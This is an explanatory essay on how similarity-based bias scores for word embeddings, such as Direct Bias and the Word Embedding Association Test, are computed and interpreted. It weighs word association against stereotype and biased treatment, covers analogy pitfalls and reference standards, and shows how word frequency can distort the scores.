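# Similarity-based bias scores: whether they show bias or only word association, and what must be measured alongside them

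## How similarity-based bias scores are computed

A similarity-based bias score measures how close the vector of a word or text is to vectors that represent social groups, such as women and men, or Black and white Americans. A vector is a list of numbers that a program derives from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. If the vector for "nurse" is closer to the one for "she" than to the one for "he", the difference between the two similarities places "nurse" on the female side. Computer scientists published the two founding scores in 2016 and 2017. Researchers have since used such scores well beyond computer science, and they often report a large difference as bias. Critics reply that the difference may show only that certain words tend to appear together in text. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how the score is computed.

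### Word vectors

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word or a text. Methods for producing embeddings rest on an observation that linguists made in the 1950s: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate it with "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but finds it next to garlic, rice and "delicious", where spinach and chard also turn up, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is a relative of morning glory, and some English speakers call it water spinach.)

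The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Each count records how often another word in the vocabulary appears within a window around the word being represented, say four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" 2 times. For "digital" the counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. A full count vector has an entry for each of perhaps 50,000 words, and most entries are zero.

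Later methods produce much shorter vectors, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. The best-known program, word2vec, produces them as a by-product of guessing which words are neighbours. It starts by giving each word a random vector. Then it works through the text and pairs each word with its actual neighbours (apricot, jam) and with words drawn at random (apricot, Tolstoy). For each pair, it calculates the dot product of the two vectors (defined below), which is a single number x. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns x into a probability that the pair are real neighbours. An x of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an x of 2 gives 0.88. The program then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the probability for real neighbours and lower it for random ones. Words that share many neighbours are adjusted in similar ways and end up with similar vectors,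 even though the program is given no definitions or list of which words concern women.

GloVe, another widely used method, is based on how often words occur together across the whole text collection. With either method, the width of the window affects which words come out as similar. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels. With a window of two words on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools. With five words, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", characters from the same books.

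Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. "Mouse" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding sentence, so each occurrence of "mouse" has its own vector. The original bias scores rely on static embeddings.

### Cosine and projection

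To compare two vectors v and w, one multiplies their entries position by position and adds up the products. The result is the dot product:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

It is high when both vectors have large entries in the same positions. It also grows with the length of either vector, where length means

|v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

and frequent words have long count vectors simply because they occur near more words, more often. Dividing the dot product by both lengths removes this influence. What remains is the cosine similarity:

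cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the Wikipedia counts above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Researchers often divide every vector by its length in advance, so that each has length 1 and the dot product of any two equals their cosine.

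Projection, the other tool, measures how far a vector extends along a chosen direction g:

projection of w on g = (w · g) / |g|

If w is a unit vector, its projection on g equals its cosine with g. In bias measurement, the direction g is usually a difference between word vectors, such as he − she. The subtraction cancels what the two vectors have in common (both words are singular pronouns that refer to people) and leaves their differences.

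Suppose an embedding had only two dimensions, with he = (1, 0), she = (0, 1) and nurse = (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of "nurse" with "he" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and with "she" it is 0.8. The direction he − she is (1, −1), whose length is √2, or about 1.414, so the projection of "nurse" on it is (0.6 − 0.8) / 1.414 = −0.141. The projection is negative because "nurse" is on the "she" side, and small because the vector is almost at right angles to the direction, at about 98 degrees.

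### The gender direction and Direct Bias

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) set out to show that a popular word embedding contained gender stereotypes, and then to remove them. They took 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, kept those for 26,377 frequent words and phrases, and scaled each vector to unit length.

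"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" treats unequal distances from "nurse" to "woman" and "man" as suggesting bias, because "nurse" is gender-neutral by definition. It does not count the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" as bias in itself, since "nurse" is also somewhat close to "man" and all three words refer to human beings. The criterion excludes gendered words such as "brother", which should be closer to "man".

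They first projected occupation words onto the line between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were at the "he" end. They also asked ten American crowd-workers per word whether the occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A GloVe embedding of web pages ordered the occupations similarly to the news embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

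A single pair of words is a shaky basis for a direction, however. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and people use it for humans in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, among them she and he, mother and father, and Mary and John, and computed the ten differences. From these they extracted the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation among them. In their data it accounted for most of it. They called this the gender direction, g, and used it to define a score for a whole embedding:

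Direct Bias = (1/n) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over n words w that ought to be neutral. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, Direct Bias is the average absolute cosine between a neutral word and the gender direction. With c = 0, any overlap, however slight, counts as 1, which Bolukbasi and colleagues thought suitable where even a faint preference would be unacceptable, as in college admissions. For 327 occupation words and c = 1, they obtained 0.08 and concluded that many of these words have a substantial component along the gender direction. Because the formula uses absolute values, Direct Bias does not show which gender the words lean towards.

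The same paper also measures indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. The measure is the fraction of the words' similarity that disappears when the gender component is removed from both vectors and they are rescaled to unit length. For "receptionist" and "softball", the fraction was 67%. Removing the gender component is also the main step in the paper's proposed repair. It gives every neutral word a cosine of zero with g, which reduces Direct Bias to zero.

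### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, set out to test whether ordinary text contains the associations that psychologists had already measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely the ideas are linked in the mind. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and named the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

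The test needs four lists of words. Two are target sets, X and Y, such as the names of flowers and of insects, and two are attribute sets, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the article, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain that lists are necessary because most words have several meanings, which makes comparing just two words noisy. They took all their lists from the psychological studies they were replicating.

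Each target word w first gets a word score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means w is on average closer to the words in A than to those in B. In the two-dimensional example, if A contains only "he" and B contains only "she", the score of "nurse" is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

The projection of "nurse" was −0.141, which is −0.2 divided by √2. This is no accident of the example. For any unit vectors,

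projection of w on (he − she) = (cos(w, he) − cos(w, she)) / |he − she|

The numerator is the word score, and the divisor is the same for every word w. The divisor is √2 here because the vectors for "he" and "she" are at right angles. If their cosine were 0.68, the divisor would be 0.8 and every projection would be 1.25 times the word score. Either way, the WEAT word score and the projection rank all words in the same order and give each word the same sign. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) make the same observation in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, from a two-dimensional drawing of occupations between "he" and "she".

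With longer attribute lists, the same algebra holds, with the average vector of A replacing "he" and the average vector of B replacing "she". A principal component of ten pair differences usually points in a slightly different direction from the difference between two averages, and when it does, the two original scores are no longer exactly proportional.

WEAT next compares the two target sets. Let X contain "engineer" and "carpenter", with word scores of 0.2 and 0.1, and let Y contain "librarian" and "nurse", with −0.1 and −0.2. The effect size is

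d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together

The means are 0.15 and −0.15, so the numerator is 0.30. The four scores have a mean of zero and their squares add up to 0.10. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.025, so the standard deviation is 0.158. The effect size d is 0.30 / 0.158, or about 1.90. When the two sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.0, which it reaches when all words in X share one score and all words in Y share a lower one. Because d is a ratio, it stays the same if every word score shrinks tenfold. In the one-pair case, projections give the same d as word scores.

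Published values differ slightly depending on which standard deviation the software computes. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) reimplemented the test and report in the supplementary materials to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that the original code used the unbiased estimate, which divides by one less than the number of words. With that estimate, the four occupations give 1.64. The difference is negligible for some of the original lists, which contain dozens of words.

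With c = 1 and he − she as the gender direction, Direct Bias for the same four words is the average of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, divided by √2, or about 0.106. Direct Bias averages how far the words lean towards either gender, while the effect size compares two groups that the researcher chose in advance. If all four occupations leaned equally towards "he", Direct Bias would be positive, but the difference between X and Y would be zero.

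Caliskan and colleagues used a permutation test to find out how easily chance could produce such a contrast. Its statistic is the sum of the word scores in X minus the sum in Y, here 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. If the target sets did not differ, it would not matter which word belonged to which set. The test therefore divides the pooled target words into two equal groups in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic exceeds the original one. Four words allow six divisions, with statistics of 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.6. None exceeds 0.6, so the p-value is 0. May and colleagues also count ties, which includes the original division and makes the p-value 1/6.

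Two sets of eight words can be redivided in 12,870 ways, so a computer can check them all, but two sets of 25 allow more than a hundred trillion divisions. The original code drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the results and took the p-value from the curve's tail. May and colleagues dropped the normal curve because their data did not always fit it. They check every division when there are at most 100,000, and otherwise use a sample.

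Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding pretrained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They replicated every association they tested. The table compares the effect sizes that psychologists had measured in people with those for the word vectors.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | d, people | d, word vectors | p, word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
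| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
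| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

The two columns of effect sizes are not on a common scale, because the spread comes from differences between people in the psychological studies and between words in WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly.

They also correlated word scores with facts about the world, using a variant that scores one word at a time. It divides the gap in mean cosines by the spread of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. Across 50 occupations, the occupation word's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in that occupation in 2015. For first names used by both men and women, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. They concluded that text contains recoverable imprints of human associations, whether harmless,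 as with flowers, or troubling, as with race, or simply accurate.

### Sentences and contextual models

A contextual model has no single vector for "nurse", so anyone running WEAT on such a model must first choose which vectors to use. For the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), May and colleagues inserted each word from the WEAT lists into templates, producing sentences like "This is Katie." and "That is happy.", and applied the WEAT formulas to the vectors of whole sentences. They kept the templates nearly empty of meaning so that the score would reflect the inserted word. For some models the sentence vector is the average of the word vectors. For BERT they used the vector of a special marker that stands before every sentence. Using sentences and phrases also let them test groups that no single word names, such as Black women.

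Another approach still compares individual words. For each word, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, take up to 20 sentences containing it from a fixed text collection, run them through the model and combine the word's vectors into one. After correcting for anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a few directions, they apply the 2017 formulas unchanged. They report that researchers have adapted WEAT to images, speech and generated video, and have used tests of this kind on legal opinions, clinical notes and 200 years of stereotypes about social groups.

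All these scores are intrinsic measures, meaning that researchers compute them from a model's vectors or associations while the model performs no task. Researchers compute extrinsic measures from a system's outputs when it performs a task. In the tests Schröder and colleagues describe, for example, a program has to decide which person in a sentence "he" or "she" refers to, and some of the sentences contradict a gender stereotype.

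## Association, stereotype and biased treatment

Researchers have used "racial bias" to describe very different findings. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, lists three. In word embeddings, African American names are closer to unpleasant words than European American names are. Programs that rate the emotion in a text give different scores to sentences containing the two kinds of names. Programs that detect offensive language rate tweets with features of African American English as more offensive than tweets without them. Only the first finding is a similarity score, and it describes vectors without measuring what any program does with them. Concluding from such a score that a system treats people unfairly requires several further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

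### Kinds of association

A lexical association is a statistical relationship between words that comes from the contexts they share, whatever its social meaning. Two words may occur together, as "male" and "nurse" do in "male nurse", or they may appear in similar contexts without occurring together, as "ongchoi" and "spinach" might. These two kinds of association can link the same word to opposite genders. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", while "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Anyone who only counted these pairs would conclude that nursing is more male than quarterbacking, because writers tend to mention what is unusual and omit what is expected. Word vectors draw on a wider range of contexts, and in the Google News embedding "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male".

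A lexical association need not involve a social group, or even an opinion. The verb "cause" has a neutral meaning but mostly appears near bad outcomes such as damage and death. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* studies words like this, which appear near pleasant or unpleasant words in text although people rate them as neutral when asked directly. Such words can score clearly on a pleasant-unpleasant scale without expressing an attitude.

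Other associations hold by definition. "Queen" is close to "woman" because queens are women. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 word pairs to complete "she is to x as he is to y", and showed each pair to ten crowd-workers. At least five workers judged 72 of the pairs appropriate to gender, such as queen and king, and 29 to be stereotypes, such as sewing and carpentry.

Other associations reflect a social fact. Most nurses are women, and accurate writing about nurses will reflect this even if no writer has a view on who should be a nurse. The fact may hold only for the people the text discusses. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) found that "librarian" leans male in English Wikipedia, contrary to the current American stereotype. They explain that Wikipedia mostly discusses librarians in high posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which men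 have historically held.

A stereotype, by contrast, is a belief about what people are like. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition, a fixed and overgeneralized belief about a group, and make it more precise for language. In their account, an utterance stereotypes when it presents members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats the shared trait, even a flattering one, as a mark of truly belonging. "A real woman would rather nurse than operate" meets this definition, but "most nurses are women" does not. Either sentence could bring "nurse" and "woman" closer together in an embedding, and their cosine similarity would not distinguish the two cases because it does not capture qualifiers such as "real" and "most".

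Blodgett and colleagues use two established terms for the harms a system can cause. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes things like credit or jobs unfairly. Biased treatment here means a difference in what a system does to people or texts that is caused by a group signal rather than relevant evidence. It includes unfair hiring, as well as the higher offensiveness scores for African American English if the dialect, not the content, produces them.

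A test item in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) helps to separate biased treatment from a true association. A man and a woman have each recently performed surgery on a patient, and the question is which of them is more likely to be a doctor. If most surgeons are men, a system that chose the man would be relying on an accurate association. But it would have no good reason to distinguish between them, because someone who performs surgery is almost certainly a doctor, and the overall proportion adds almost nothing about these two people.

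### Four steps from a score to biased treatment

The inference from a similarity score to biased treatment has four steps:

1. The score reflects an association in the vectors.
2. The association in the vectors reflects an association in the text.
3. The association is undesirable by a stated standard.
4. A system treats people differently because of the association.

A score can fail to reflect the vectors because of its formula. Bommasani and Liang examined a measure that Manzini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing more than two groups. Applied to "scientist" and two genders, it is proportional to cos(scientist, man) + cos(scientist, woman). Measuring a difference in association requires subtracting one similarity from the other, but this measure adds them, so a word equally close to both genders can receive a high value.

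The choice of words can also change a bias score. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with each of ten standard gender pairs. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned toward the same gender with all ten. On one projection measure, "surgeon" was male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". On the WEAT word score, using "she" and "he", "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" female. Each score correctly describes particular vectors, but none of them alone shows that the embedding associates surgery with men.

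Even a stable association in the vectors may not come from what the text says about people, because word frequency and the overall shape of the embedding space also affect cosine similarity. Readers can also misinterpret a sound score, for instance by taking the closeness of "nurse" and "female" to mean that the text often mentions female nurses.

There may be nothing wrong with an association that the text does contain. Examples are the association between flowers and pleasant words, which Caliskan and colleagues tested, and the one between "queen" and women.

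An undesirable association may have no effect on what a system does. Bommasani and Liang compared the training text of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with its internal vectors and 250,000 texts it had generated. The gender associations of occupations were stronger in the vectors than in the training text, but the generated texts were marginally less skewed than the training text. Bommasani and Liang warn that associations with no visible effect on generated text could still affect what the model does once developers adapt it to another task.

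### The programmer and the homemaker

"Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", the example in the title of the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, became the best-known evidence of bias in embeddings. To complete such an analogy, a program starts from the vector for "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman", and looks for the nearest word. With unit vectors, this means finding the word d with the highest value of

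cos(d, computer programmer) + [cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man)]

The part in square brackets is the WEAT word score of d, with one word in each attribute list. A word can therefore score highest by being close to "computer programmer", by being much closer to "woman" than to the other attribute word, or by a combination of the two.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy software never returns any of the three words in the question. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", it therefore cannot return "computer programmer", which is arguably the answer to expect from an unbiased embedding. When they removed the restriction, they got that answer. Likewise, "he is to doctor as she is to" produced "nurse" with the restriction and "doctor" without it.

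This discredits the analogy as evidence of bias, but it does not show that the embedding is neutral. "Computer programmer" has a cosine of 1 with itself and, according to Zhang and colleagues, 0.50 with "homemaker". Without the restriction on returning input words, "homemaker" would therefore need a word score at least 0.50 higher than that of "computer programmer" to be the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of such scores was only 0.053 across ten gender pairs and 48,088 frequent words, so hardly any word could make up that difference, whatever gender associations the embedding had learned. Removing the restriction also affects ordinary analogies. In tests by Nissim and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on a standard set from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because of answers like "man is to king as woman is to king".

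Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the "homemaker" analogy to word similarity, not gender bias. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77 and are each other's nearest neighbours, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the starting vector, and the answer is likely to be a close neighbour of the starting word. For example, "man is to apple as woman is to" gives "apples". When they tried 550 word pairs that have nothing to do with gender, the program returned the second word of the pair 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when the pair was a singular and its plural. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" are unusually similar compared with random pairs, whose cosine averages 0.13. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this similarity is noise, because neither term is common and they see no obvious linguistic relation between them.

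That conclusion seems too strong. Similarity explains why the answer is close to "computer programmer", but not why "homemaker" ranks above the other words nearby. The word's gender score also contributes to that choice, and "homemaker" had the most female score of the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues projected, so gender probably helped to select it. The analogy gives no way to separate the two influences.

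Analogy results also depend a good deal on the researcher's choices. "He is to actor as she is to" has a correct answer, but "he is to doctor as she is to" has no clear one if "doctor" is not allowed. The alternative formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues devised for generating analogies can return "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist", depending on the vocabulary size and on how similar the two words must be. Nissim and colleagues also describe a paper whose first version reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They still found an apparently biased result by looking through the list of answers.

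Both critical papers still accept that embeddings contain human biases, and the tests by Caliskan and colleagues found them without using analogies. But the evidence is better for sets of words than for single words. Zhang and colleagues took 58 trait words from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits considered desirable in men or in women, and checked whether each word leaned towards the expected gender. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the WEAT word score, kappa averaged 0.17 over the ten gender pairs, with 0.35 for "she" and "he" and 0.07 for "woman" and "man". Even for animal names that specify a sex, such as "lioness", the average was only 0.42.

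### Bias relative to what?

Bommasani and Liang define social bias as how far the observed associations between a concept and a set of groups diverge from reference associations. A translation program that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data is unbiased relative to those data, but may be biased relative to some standard for society. *On Measuring Bias in Online Information* (2017) makes the same point about search engines and social media, whose content can be judged biased only by comparison with a norm. For the political slant of Twitter's search results, the norm might be the slant of all tweets containing the search terms.

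The calculation begins with the strength of the association between the concept and each group. Dividing each strength by their total turns them into shares p that add up to 1. The bias is then the distance between these shares and the reference shares q:

bias = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

With two groups and equal reference shares, this reduces to the difference between the two strengths divided by their sum. Bommasani and Liang show that several older measures, including Caliskan and colleagues' association measure, are special cases up to scaling. Those measures also use equal association as their reference, even where nobody states it.

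The word "nurse" shows how much the choice of reference matters. Bommasani and Liang trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to judge whether a passage of English Wikipedia associates a nurse with women or with men. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), the longer version of their paper, reports a result of +0.111. The published values run from −0.5 to +0.5, which suggests that they are the female share minus one half, so the female share here would be 0.611. This example assumes that women make up 88% of nurses, which is about right for the United States, and uses English Wikipedia, a large part of BERT's training text, as the training-data reference.

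| Reference | Female share in the reference | BERT's share minus the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 0.500 | +0.111 | Too female |
| Labour force | 0.880 | −0.269 | Too male |
| Wikipedia, by word counts | 0.597 | +0.014 | Almost no bias |
| Wikipedia, by human judgment | 0.873 | −0.262 | Too male |

The last two rows both use the training data as the reference. One relies on word counts from passages that contain words for only one gender, and the other on human annotators who read passages and judged the association. The verdict can therefore still depend on how the training data is measured. The human judgments are arguably the better comparison here, since the classifier learned to imitate them.

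Shares based on cosines can rank occupations, but it makes little sense to subtract labour statistics from them. "Businesswoman" is female by definition, yet its value in the word2vec embedding is only +0.174, a share of 0.674. Comparing that share with a workforce that is 100% female would make the word appear heavily biased towards men.

No measurement can show which reference a bias score should be compared with. Equal association is a natural standard for a program that ranks job applicants, but a poor one for a program that estimates how many nurses are women. Comparing a model with its training data can show whether training has strengthened an association, but the data may also be objectionable. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Arvind Narayanan, one of WEAT's inventors, advises against trying to sanitize the language that machines learn from. He prefers an explicit procedure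 for deciding what is acceptable.

The same dispute arises over text written by recent language models. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 75 story openings about each of 106 occupations. The average male share was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in American labour statistics, depending on the model. In 35 occupations at least 80% of the main characters were women, and in only 5 were at least 80% men. Yet when Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male, the order for all ten models was closer to people's ratings of gender stereotypes than to the labour statistics. Models can overrepresent women and still follow stereotypes, because the overall share of women can rise while the order of the occupations stays much the same.

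### Unstated harms, and the case for the scores

A reference defines what counts as a deviation but doesn't explain why the deviation is harmful. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers on bias often omit this explanation. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, about a third had no apparent normative motive, and often focused on system performance instead. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers, and these were especially likely to cite hypothetical, unmeasured later effects, such as unfair résumé filtering, as their justification.

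Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The work on offensive-language detectors comes closer to this than most. If a detector gives tweets in African American English higher scores, a platform may remove more of them, which leaves the speakers less room to take part online, and they may also have to change how they write. A gap between two sets of names in a WEAT test does not show who might be harmed, how or why, so the researcher has to explain this.

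Defenders of similarity scores can reply that an association may do harm before anyone loses a job or a loan. Blodgett and colleagues themselves argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps maintain social hierarchies. Even a pleasant association can do harm. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues say that associating women with "attractive" may lead to discrimination against them if it weakens their association with "professional". On this view, if a group's names are close to unpleasant words, that already shows something about how the group is portrayed.

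This argument is persuasive for the text from which the vectors come, because people wrote that text and other people read it. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) review studies of this kind for social psychologists and conclude that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias, and can identify subtle biases that writers may not express openly. The argument is weaker for a vector inside a program, which no user ever sees. Corvi and colleagues treat representational harms as real-world effects of a system's outputs, and by that definition a vector does no such harm until it affects an output. They also acknowledge that their framework is used to judge outputs one at a time, so it is not designed for a skew that appears only across many outputs. For example, thousands of stories about female nurses might together convey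 a stereotype even though no single story does.

The other argument for the scores is that they give early warning. Developers build embeddings into larger systems, where an association can influence results. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University. If two students' web pages differ only in the names "John" and "Mary", and the embedding places computer science terms closer to "John", a search engine that relies on the embedding will rank John's page above Mary's. That would be biased treatment, and developers could have seen the risk in the similarity score before anyone ran a search.

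The example is hypothetical, and how well it applies to a real system depends on how directly that system uses the cosine. If a program ranks people by similarity alone, a gap in similarity changes the ranking unless something corrects it. If other components come between the similarity and the result, they may weaken or override the association. Bommasani and Liang report that their own scores correlate with the gender make-up of American occupations, but this compares an embedding with the labour market, not with any system's behaviour.

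## Scores distorted by word frequency and by the shape of the embedding space

Word vectors reflect how common each word is as well as the contexts it occurs in, and they tend to cluster in one part of the embedding space. Both properties affect cosine similarity, so a bias score can appear, vanish or change sign even when what writers say about the groups has not changed.

### Frequency and vector length

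Dividing by vector length, as cosine similarity does, removes the advantage that frequent words have in raw counts. With word2vec and GloVe, however, the same division can make a comparison depend on word frequency when it otherwise would not, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*.

Their argument starts by defining a word w as neutral between two attribute words x and y if it has the same co-occurrence statistic with both. In word2vec, that statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies predict. Suppose "door" makes up one in a thousand of the words near "he" and the same share of the words near "she". It has the same PMI with both, so it is neutral, even if "he" appears three times as often as "she" in the text.

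Training pushes the dot product of two word vectors towards this statistic. For the proof, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the fit is perfect. A neutral word then has the same dot product, m, with x and with y, and its WEAT word score is

s(w) = m / (|w| |x|) − m / (|w| |y|) = (m / |w|) × (1/|x| − 1/|y|)

The score depends on the lengths of x and y, and these depend on frequency. Earlier work had found that the squared length of a word vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's probability p:

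|x|² = α₁ log p(x) + α₂

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, WEAT gives a neutral word a score of zero only if the attribute words x and y are equally frequent. If their frequencies differ, their vectors differ in length, and the neutral word gets a non-zero score.

For example, let w be a unit vector whose dot product with each of the attribute words x and y is 0.5, and let x have length 2 and y have length 1. The cosines are 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 and 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so the score is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The word w appears to be associated with y, although it occurs at the same rate near x and y.

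The proposition holds only if m is not zero, a condition that Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out. If m is zero, both cosines are zero whatever the lengths. The direction of the error also depends on the sign of m. With m = −0.5, the same neutral word scores +0.25 and appears to be associated with x. m can be negative because word2vec's dot products approximate PMI minus log k, where k is the number of random words it draws for each real neighbour. A word that occurs near x and y exactly as often as chance predicts has a PMI of zero, so its dot product should be negative when k is above 1.

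Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude that WEAT "systematically overestimates" bias. Proposition 1 does not justify "systematically", because it concerns neutral words, for which any error is an overestimate. If a word already has an association, the same difference in length can shrink, cancel or reverse that association. In the examples below, w is a unit vector.

| Dot product with x | Dot product with y | Score if x and y both have length 2 | Score if x has length 2 and y length 1 | Effect of unequal lengths |
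|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | A score appears |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | The score vanishes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.10 | The score changes sign |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.15 | −0.55 | The score grows |

Here the unequal lengths exaggerate an association only when it already favours y, the word with the shorter vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues also support their claim with an argument about tests that have one word in each set. They propose a measure called RIPA, which does not divide by the lengths of individual words.

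A full WEAT also has some protection against the problem because it compares two target sets, so an error that is the same for every target word cancels out. The error remains when the two sets differ in m. Suppose all the target words are neutral unit vectors, but m is 0.5 for those in X and 0.2 for those in Y. Their scores are −0.25 and −0.10, the standard deviation is 0.075, and the effect size is −0.15 / 0.075 = −2.0. This is the largest possible magnitude, even though none of the words occurs at a higher rate near x than near y.

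In the English Wikipedia of 2021, "man" is nearly twice as frequent as "woman", and "he" occurs 11.8 million times against 3.5 million for "she". "Boy" and "girl" are closer, at 124,326 and 141,616 occurrences. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore overstate the balance when they write that distortion from word frequency often goes unnoticed in gender tests because pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common.

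### Bias scores from shuffled text

Those counts come from *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, a study of real embeddings by Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022). They trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia and calculated the WEAT word score of about 222,000 words, using eight female and eight male attribute words. Frequent words leaned male on average with both methods, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

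Frequent words may really occur in more male contexts in Wikipedia. To test this, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all of its roughly 1.7 billion words and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context, so "nurse" is no more likely to occur near "she" than "admiral" is, and only frequency can produce a systematic score. They shuffled and trained five times and averaged each word's scores.

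The male lean still grew with frequency under both methods, and for words with about 10,000 occurrences or more it was large relative to the spread of the scores. These words make up only about 5% of the vocabulary, but they probably include most of the everyday words that researchers put on their lists. A measure based on PMI, which uses only co-occurrence counts, showed no clear trend with frequency.

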